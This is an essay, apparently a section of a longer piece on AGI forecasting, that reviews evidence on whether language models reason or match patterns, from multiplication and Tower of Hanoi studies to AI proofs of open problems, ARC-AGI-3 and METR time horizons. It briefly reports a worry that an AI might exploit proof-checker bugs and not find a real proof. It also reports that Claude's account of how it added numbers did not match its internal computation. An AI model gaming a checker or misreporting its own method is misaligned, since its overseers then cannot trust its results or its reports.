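*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that such results are unsurprising, because a system's strengths and weaknesses reflect the problem it was trained to solve, which for a language model is predicting the next word of ordinary text. On this view, it is remarkable that models can even do tasks such as rot-13, a simple code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet.

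Later research suggests that some of these failures come from using the wrong approach. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied distilled reasoning models on arithmetic with changed rules. By default, the models mostly calculated the answer without checking it. When the researchers made the answer begin with a word such as "Okay", which tends to introduce a more exploratory style, performance improved by up to 60%. The models were already capable of a better method, but whether they used it depended on irrelevant wording. This supports a limited form of the pattern-matching account, in which similarity to training examples determines which method a model uses, even if the method itself is sound.

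*MemoReason* (2026) tests whether models reason as well about invented facts as about real ones. It pairs questions about real documents with questions about fictitious documents that have the same structure. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the fictitious documents, but models rarely gave the real-world fact as their wrong answer. Models therefore still depend on familiarity, as the pattern-matching account predicts, but they are not simply repeating what they remember, and the cause is unknown.

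### Longer calculations

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested how models perform as problems need more steps. On multiplication, one of the tasks, GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell towards zero for longer numbers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at new problems of the sizes it had practised, but failed at larger ones. Neither showing it every step of the calculation nor $50,000 worth of extra training changed this.

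Dziri and colleagues explain the failures by breaking each calculation into a graph of small operations. To multiply 49 by 7, one calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then calculates 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. The step that produces the carried 6 uses only 7 × 9, so it also occurs in 7 × 29. They counted how often the pieces of each test problem had occurred in the training examples, and found that the pieces were much more common when the model's answer was right. They conclude that the model matches and joins familiar pieces, which corresponds to the third row of the table above. But the evidence is a correlation, and common pieces may also be easier.

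Some correct answers did not depend on the written steps. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not practised, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation. But there are 810,000 such products, and few of them can have been common in the training text. The model may instead have calculated the answers in a way that its written steps did not reflect.

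### Apple's puzzles and the replies

Shojaee and colleagues applied the same idea to reasoning models in 2025. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary, including the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and eight take 255. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit.

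Two results fit the pattern-matching account especially well. First, giving the models the algorithm did not help them solve larger puzzles. Second, Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web.

The paper drew many replies. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, made three main objections:

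- **Output limits.** A move takes about ten tokens to write. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or some 330,000 tokens, and Lawsen puts the models' limits at 64,000 to 100,000. Some stopped early and explained that the full list would be too long.
- **Impossible puzzles.** With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution. The models scored zero on it anyway.
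- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the impossible puzzles. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) accept that performance collapses but argue that flaws in the experiment undermine Apple's explanation.

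Apple's revised version leaves out the impossible puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The collapse remains, because it begins at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens did not help.

Lawsen's program is not strong evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may have memorized the code. The program does show that the models had access to the general procedure in some form, but they could not carry it out by hand.

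Occasional slips are not enough to explain this. A model that averaged one mistake every 40 moves, regardless of puzzle size, would solve 46% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solutions to these two puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves, so a model that followed the standard algorithm should have got about equally far in both. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a smaller model broke the rules on move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, and its output marked the puzzle as solved at move 63. A seven-disk puzzle takes at least 127 moves, while a six-disk puzzle takes at least 63.

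These results describe models from 2025. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's findings were wrong and came from a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, but gave no figures. Kambhampati agrees that newer models can follow longer chains of steps. He thinks they mostly have more examples to draw on and have not learned the underlying algorithm.

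### Toy models and large ones

Outsiders don't know exactly what data the leading companies train their models on, so it is hard to prove that a problem is new to a model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by training models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations, rot-13 (APPLE becomes NCCYR) and moving the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). They then had to apply two operations in a row, writing out the steps before the answer (a chain of thought).

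The models got every solution right on familiar combinations. Models trained on every combination except moving the first letter twice solved only 0.01% of the problems that required it. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. A general procedure would have worked in all these cases.

The score of 0.01% exaggerates the failure because it counts only perfect solutions. The average edit distance was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is perfect, so much of what the models wrote was right. They also learned the missing combination quickly when it made up about 0.015% of further training data. Either they already had most of the skill, or they needed very little data to learn one more pattern.

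Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + sampling error

B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training data, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, so it cannot show that a model must fail on unfamiliar problems. If Δ is 1, the limit is at least 2B, so the theorem allows any result from complete failure to perfect success.

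The blogger Goedecke objects that toy models cannot support broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because reasoning probably requires language. The narrow training is also a problem, because seeing only a few combinations of two operations does little to teach a model that operations can be combined freely. A large model has seen countless procedures combined in countless ways. Zhao and colleagues partly answer this by further training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the letter problems, and report similar trends. Those models had already been trained on ordinary text, but they too saw the new operations only in a narrow set of examples. The experiments show convincingly that step-by-step training examples need not produce a general procedure, but not that training on much more varied text fails to produce one.

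### Whether written reasoning is a record

Kambhampati bases his view partly on experiments with chains of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, his group replaced a model's correct written reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that models sometimes did as well with strings of dots as with readable reasoning. A study of reasoning models with public parameters found that 30% to 60% of the written steps had almost no effect on the answers to maths questions.

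A sensible-looking solution is therefore weak evidence that a model reasoned its way to the answer. Flawed or meaningless text is also weak evidence that it did not, because much of the network's computation never appears in writing. This also weakens the critics' evidence, including the right answers with faulty working in the multiplication study.

"Approximate retrieval" is hard to test on the newest models. Kambhampati accepts that an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. No model could have recalled that answer, but one can always suppose that it combined pieces of other proofs. To make predictions, his account would have to specify how closely a problem must resemble the training text before a model can solve it. Dziri and colleagues could attempt this for multiplication because they chose the training problems themselves.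 To do the same for frontier models, outsiders would need the training data, which the companies keep secret.

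## Evidence that models do more than match patterns

A correct answer to an altered test question doesn't show how the model reached it. Researchers have therefore looked inside models, asked them to combine skills in ways rarely found in training text, and given them unsolved problems. Simple recall can't explain the results on many of these tasks. Most of the results are consistent with a model chaining and recombining pieces it has learned, so the prospect of near-term AGI depends on how far such recombination can go.

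### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, the researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, with 30 million "features" in place of neurons. A feature often corresponds to one idea, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6. The researchers traced how features activated one another on the way to an answer, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

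Given "36+59=", the model works along two paths at once:

1. Early features represent each number both roughly (about 36, about 60) and by its last digit (6 and 9).
2. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates one for a sum near 92.
3. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates one for a sum that ends in 5.
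4. Together, the two results select 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Memorising every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would take 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 100. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the model predicted an end at minute 45. It also helped predict the year in an academic citation from the journal's volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

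The last-digit table is therefore a general component, but the whole strategy is not a general method for addition, because it works only if the rough estimate is within about five of the right answer. For two ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to better than one part in a billion. The school method of adding column by column works for numbers of any length. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method, including carrying the 1, but the researchers found no sign that it had used that method.

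Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that several open models do arithmetic using a small share of their neurons, each of which applies a simple rule. For example, one neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of answers in that range. Enough of these rules together make the right number the most likely answer. They accounted for most of the models' accuracy from early in training. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memory.

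The two studies describe largely the same mechanism, and Lindsey and colleagues also call the two paths heuristics. A collection of heuristics can solve sums that never appeared in training, which memorization cannot do. But unlike an algorithm, it is not guaranteed to cover every case.

### Steps that the model does not write down

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have learned that Dallas and Austin often occur together. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to Austin, but that a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

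To test whether the model got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, researchers suppressed its Texas features and activated California features taken from a question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This shows that the intermediate step affected the answer, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

The model also prepares words in advance. When it had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the next line. The researchers then activated features for other words at the same point in 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. A model that predicts one token at a time can therefore still plan several words ahead.

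Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. Translations of the same text also shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. This is evidence, though only from two models, that representations become more general with scale.

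The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. The substitute network is also an imperfect copy of the original model. The researchers therefore present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, but cannot say how common the mechanisms are.

### Combinations that nobody wrote down

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that scaling should make models better at combinations of skills as well as at single skills. They assume that every passage of text requires a random selection of skills, and that a model with lower loss fails to understand fewer passages.

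If a model fails on 4% of passages, it will understand all of five randomly chosen passages at least 80% of the time, because the chance of any failure is at most 5 × 4%. Joining the five passages creates a task that needs about five times as many skills. If scaling halves the failure rate to 2%, the model can handle ten joined passages with the same reliability. More generally, halving the reducible loss makes a model as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills. This takes about a hundred times as much compute under the original Chinchilla constants.

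The model cannot learn all these combinations one by one, because there are too many. From N skills, one can choose k in this many ways:

N! / (k! × (N − k)!)

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea called Skill-Mix. The test gives a model one of 100 topics and several skills from a list of 101, all chosen at random, and the model must write a short text on the topic that uses every skill. For example, it might have to write at most three sentences about sewing that include a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical argument and a fact of everyday physics. Five skills can be chosen in 79 million ways, which gives 7.9 billion possible tasks across the 100 topics.

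A large number of possible tasks does not by itself show that the training text lacks them, since it is large too. Suppose it has 10 trillion tokens, or 100 billion passages of 100 tokens each. Each skill occurs in 1% of passages and each topic in 0.1%, all independently of one another:

| Skills combined | Possible sets | Expected passages with a given set | Expected passages with that set on a given topic |
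|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 3 | 166,650 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 1,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 79 million | 10 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1.3 billion | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

With five skills, only about one task in a hundred would have a matching passage in the training text. If a model succeeded on 30% of these tasks, copying could explain at most about one of the 30 percentage points. The result depends strongly on how common the skills are. If each occurred in 3% of passages instead of 1%, the training text would contain more than two matching passages for the average five-skill task. Matches are also more likely because skills tend to occur together. A writer who likes metaphors, for example, probably uses other literary devices.

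GPT-4 did reasonably well at combining five skills, while smaller models struggled with three. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot" and combines skills in ways it had not seen in training. Language models did most of the grading, and people checked a sample. The test also mostly measures writing, and putting a metaphor and a fallacy into the same sentence is easier than making twenty inferences that depend on one another.

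Models can also learn a general ability to combine skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes fine-tuning models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on texts that combined two or three skills. The models got better at combining four or five skills, and at combining skills absent from those texts. The toy models trained on strings of letters had failed at a similar task after seeing far fewer combinations.

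### Which documents influence an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much individual training documents raised or lowered the probability of a model's answers. They studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the training text. Some questions asked for facts, and others required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line.

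For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents mostly differed from question to question. For mathematical questions, the influential documents rarely contained the answer or the intermediate results. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type, and they often showed how to solve such problems with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from these examples rather than retrieve answers.

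This is good evidence against recall, but the models could still have been filling in a template from a document that shows how to calculate a slope. The researchers also examined only a sample of the training text, so an answer could have been in the rest.

Experiments that change the training data support the idea that models can learn procedures separately from facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a model on abstract, structured data before ordinary text improves its later learning of language, code and mathematics. The abstract data contain almost no facts about the world, so the benefit must come from something more general than factual knowledge.

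### Proofs of open problems

An unsolved problem has no answer in the training text for a model to recall. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous ones, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It states that all the points of interest where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an equivalent form, which is that the number of primes up to n differs by not much more than the square root of n from the number expected if each integer x were prime with probability 1/ln(x).

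In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. By October, AI had proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof he had found with Claude.

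In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge on how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding case in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem about polynomials. That argument relies on how many times a polynomial is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Ideas from the simplified setting led them to try a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates the repetition that whole numbers lack, and Claude suggested how long to make the chain (√X for a sum of length X).

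The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. The statement to be proved came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

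Proof checkers can have bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, had never seen an AI agent try this without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). According to Aaronson, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, but none that had one.

Few people can yet explain the argument. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the code to 76,000 lines.

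Two other proofs that month depended less visibly on human guidance. The startup Physical Superintelligence ran a research system with a non-public Anthropic model, which proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day, according to *The Quantum Insider*. The conjecture implies that, for most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The proof has a Lean certificate, and human experts have read and understood it.

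Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. The problem, open since the 1970s, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinants of large tables. VP ≠ VNP implies that no comparably fast method using only addition and multiplication exists for permanents.

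### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can deal with situations they have read nothing about, unlike mathematics, where they can draw on a vast literature. It consists of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%.

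In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that ARC Prize had adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, respectively. Faisal (2026) stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model needed the adapted set-up to get the perfect score.

The set-ups differ in what the model can carry forward from one request to the next. According to ARC Prize, the standard one keeps only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues that the September score is therefore due to the surrounding software.

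The adapted set-up lets the model keep what it has worked out, but the model still has to work out the rules itself. People also remember their own thoughts during a game, so the higher score is the better measure of whether the model can learn unfamiliar rules. The lower score shows that the model is worse at deciding what to write down for later, which matters for long tasks.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In the standard set-up, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost from about $48,000 to about $26,000, because the model reasoned longer before each move but made fewer moves.

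In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) saw the explicit rules as vindicating his long-standing argument that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He considered their robustness the key open question and expected trouble with open-ended, real-world tasks.

The result also doesn't depend on a secret model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 using an open Chinese model. It ran for nine hours on one graphics card, without internet access. Each agent tested guesses about the rules with short sequences of moves, and kept files of the guesses it had confirmed and ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and it could not have recalled their rules. It could still have learned from similar games how to approach a new one, but this would be a general strategy for discovering rules.

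### What a defender of pattern-matching can still say

One reply is that AI systems find proofs by trying enormous numbers of possibilities. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) compares the result to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 by brute force and did not lead to much else.

But search alone cannot be the explanation. Suppose a proof requires 100 choices, each among ten valid next steps, only one of which leads towards the goal. Random choices would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, more than any computer could make. A model that chooses correctly 90% of the time succeeds once in about 38,000 attempts, and one that chooses correctly 99% of the time succeeds in more than a third of them. Lean rejects invalid steps but does not check whether valid ones are useful, so that judgement has to come from the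 model or from a person working with it.

Marcus gives much of the credit to Alpöge, who guided Claude for months, and doubts that current AI could have proved the hypothesis alone. He may be right that the hardest problem needed expert guidance, but such guidance does not explain the year's results in general. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports Quanta Magazine's contrast between this proof and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

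Another reply is that the models recombined known methods. This is largely true of the Riemann proof, which adapts Stepanov's argument and, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Finding such a connection is recombination, and human mathematicians make many of their discoveries this way. Marcus had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof, but Alpöge described one of its two starting ideas as new. Mathematicians will be better able to judge how new the proof is once they understand the argument.

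As with Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", this account implies no limit on what models can do unless its defenders specify which combinations models can't produce. In the counting example, 101 skills gave more than a billion sets of six, and mathematics has far more than 101 techniques. A defender could predict that models will fail on problems that require a concept no combination of existing ones can express. But such problems are hard to name in advance, and the Riemann hypothesis used to be a leading candidate.

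Marcus's proposed limit is easier to test. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, which can verify proofs, and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. ARC-AGI-3 also provides clear feedback, since moves have visible effects and a level ends when the player wins. The evidence for strong reasoning on new problems therefore comes mostly from tasks that give a model feedback on whether it is right.

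Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, largely agrees with Williams about which tasks AI will do well but reaches a very different conclusion. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. Williams considers it possible that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

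A limit of this kind concerns feedback, and would apply whether a system reasons or matches patterns. Human experts also learn slowly when they rarely find out whether they were right. The limit would restrict step 4 of the argument for AGI if models could not transfer what they learn on testable problems to work without a clear test, such as advising a client or running a company. The proofs and games do not measure that transfer.

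## How small gains in accuracy lengthen the tasks a model can finish

Most jobs include work that takes days or weeks and involves many steps. An agent (a model that uses tools and takes many actions in a row) can do each step well and still rarely finish, because each step is another chance for error. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore let it finish much longer tasks. Forecasters often cite the growing length of these tasks as evidence that AGI is near.

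### From accuracy per step to length of task

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. It completes t steps with probability p^t. This is the formula by which exact match makes steady progress look like a jump, but here the strict score is the one people care about. To find the longest task that the agent completes at a success rate s, we set p^t equal to s and solve for t:

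t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% makes the tasks it can finish about ten times as long. Raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% has about the same effect, though the gain is only 0.09 points instead of nine. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of single steps can make progress seem to slow while the length of tasks is still growing exponentially.

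The effect looks less dramatic when measured by error rate instead of accuracy. When accuracy is high, the number of steps a model can finish with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the errors doubles the length. Exponential growth in length requires the error rate to keep falling by the same factor in each period, and scaling laws don't guarantee that it will fall quickly. With the original Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by a little under 30%. If errors per step fell in the same proportion, tasks would become only 1.4 times as long. But errors in a particular skill can fall much faster than the average loss, as GPT-3's errors in addition did.

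### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a long task when they already had the plan and the knowledge it required. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The seven models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without written reasoning.

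All but the two smallest models almost always got the first step right. But within 15 turns, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. By the formula, its accuracy therefore averaged at most 95.5% per step. Larger models lasted considerably longer, although the task required no extra knowledge or planning. The researchers had too few model sizes to fit a scaling law, but they saw no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking.

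Accuracy also fell over the course of a run, although the formula assumes it stays constant. The growing length of the text might have caused the decline, or the models' earlier mistakes might have led to more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors, and greater model size did not help. Pretraining may be responsible, since it teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began.

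This "self-conditioning" can't explain why the runs failed so early, because it begins only after the first mistake, which already counts as failure under the strict score. It matters more in work where an agent could still correct its mistakes. Reasoning models may avoid the problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for correct answers instead of likely ones. They also couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them treat each turn separately.

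Reasoning also let models take more steps in a single turn. Even large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it. When models used reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. By the formula, the Claude and GPT-5 results correspond to accuracies of 99.95% and 99.99% per step, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 finish a task five times as long.

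Sinha and colleagues argue that models may fail at long tasks because they make mistakes carrying out the steps, even if they can reason. Their experiment, in which models keep a running total, shows that this can happen, but it leaves out the choices and unclear instructions that real tasks involve. An agent that can write code could also avoid these mistakes by using a simple program to do the sums.

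### How METR measures time horizons

Real tasks have no natural number of steps, so METR measures their length by the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

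1. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a program can score. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate: success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls.
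4. The fitted value of h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster.

In March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, because the previous set was unreliable above 16 hours.

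The doubling time of models' time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

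Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always require the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase.

Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year. If the simple formula held, agents would have to make 90% fewer errors per hour of work each year. Aschenbrenner estimates that compute and efficiency together also grow about tenfold a year, but if errors fell only as fast as the removable loss, that growth would make the tasks a model can finish just 1.4 times as long. The loss scaling law therefore cannot explain METR's trend by itself. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably explain much of the difference,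 as they did when o3 far outscored GPT-4o at almost the same loss.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for every minute of work a person would need. The hazard, meaning the chance of failing in the next minute after getting that far, then never changes, and success falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

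success = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about 0.25 times its 50% horizon, and Ord considered the difference from the prediction to be within the margin of error. He drew the model's curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a statistical test, that it fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, while using one fitted number instead of two.

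Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. People succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord put the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, which is the value after four half-lives. But 12 hours is eight 90-minute half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%, and the difference is even larger than he thought.

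In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve:

success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

In a Weibull model, the hazard (the rate of failure at each point in a task) is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For tasks eight times as long as the 50% horizon, these values predict a 9% chance of success for agents and 22% for people. The prediction for people fits their actual results well.

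*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that needs no chain of steps. It treats a task as an opponent whose strength is its length, much as a chess rating predicts the result of a game:

success = h / (h + t)

This is METR's curve with β = 1. It predicts an 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result. Success would also fall with length if long tasks were simply harder and agents never failed by accumulating small mistakes, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for compounding.

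For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the three curves imply very different lengths at higher reliability:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Task as opponent | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

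The apparent fall in hazard may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 100 minutes. The average success rate is then 72% at 10 minutes and 25% at 100 minutes. Someone who assumed a single constant hazard would extrapolate from the 72% and predict 3.6% at 100 minutes. Seeing 25% instead, they would conclude that the hazard had fallen, although it is constant in every task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any METR curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curve could also arise if the hazard rose during each task.

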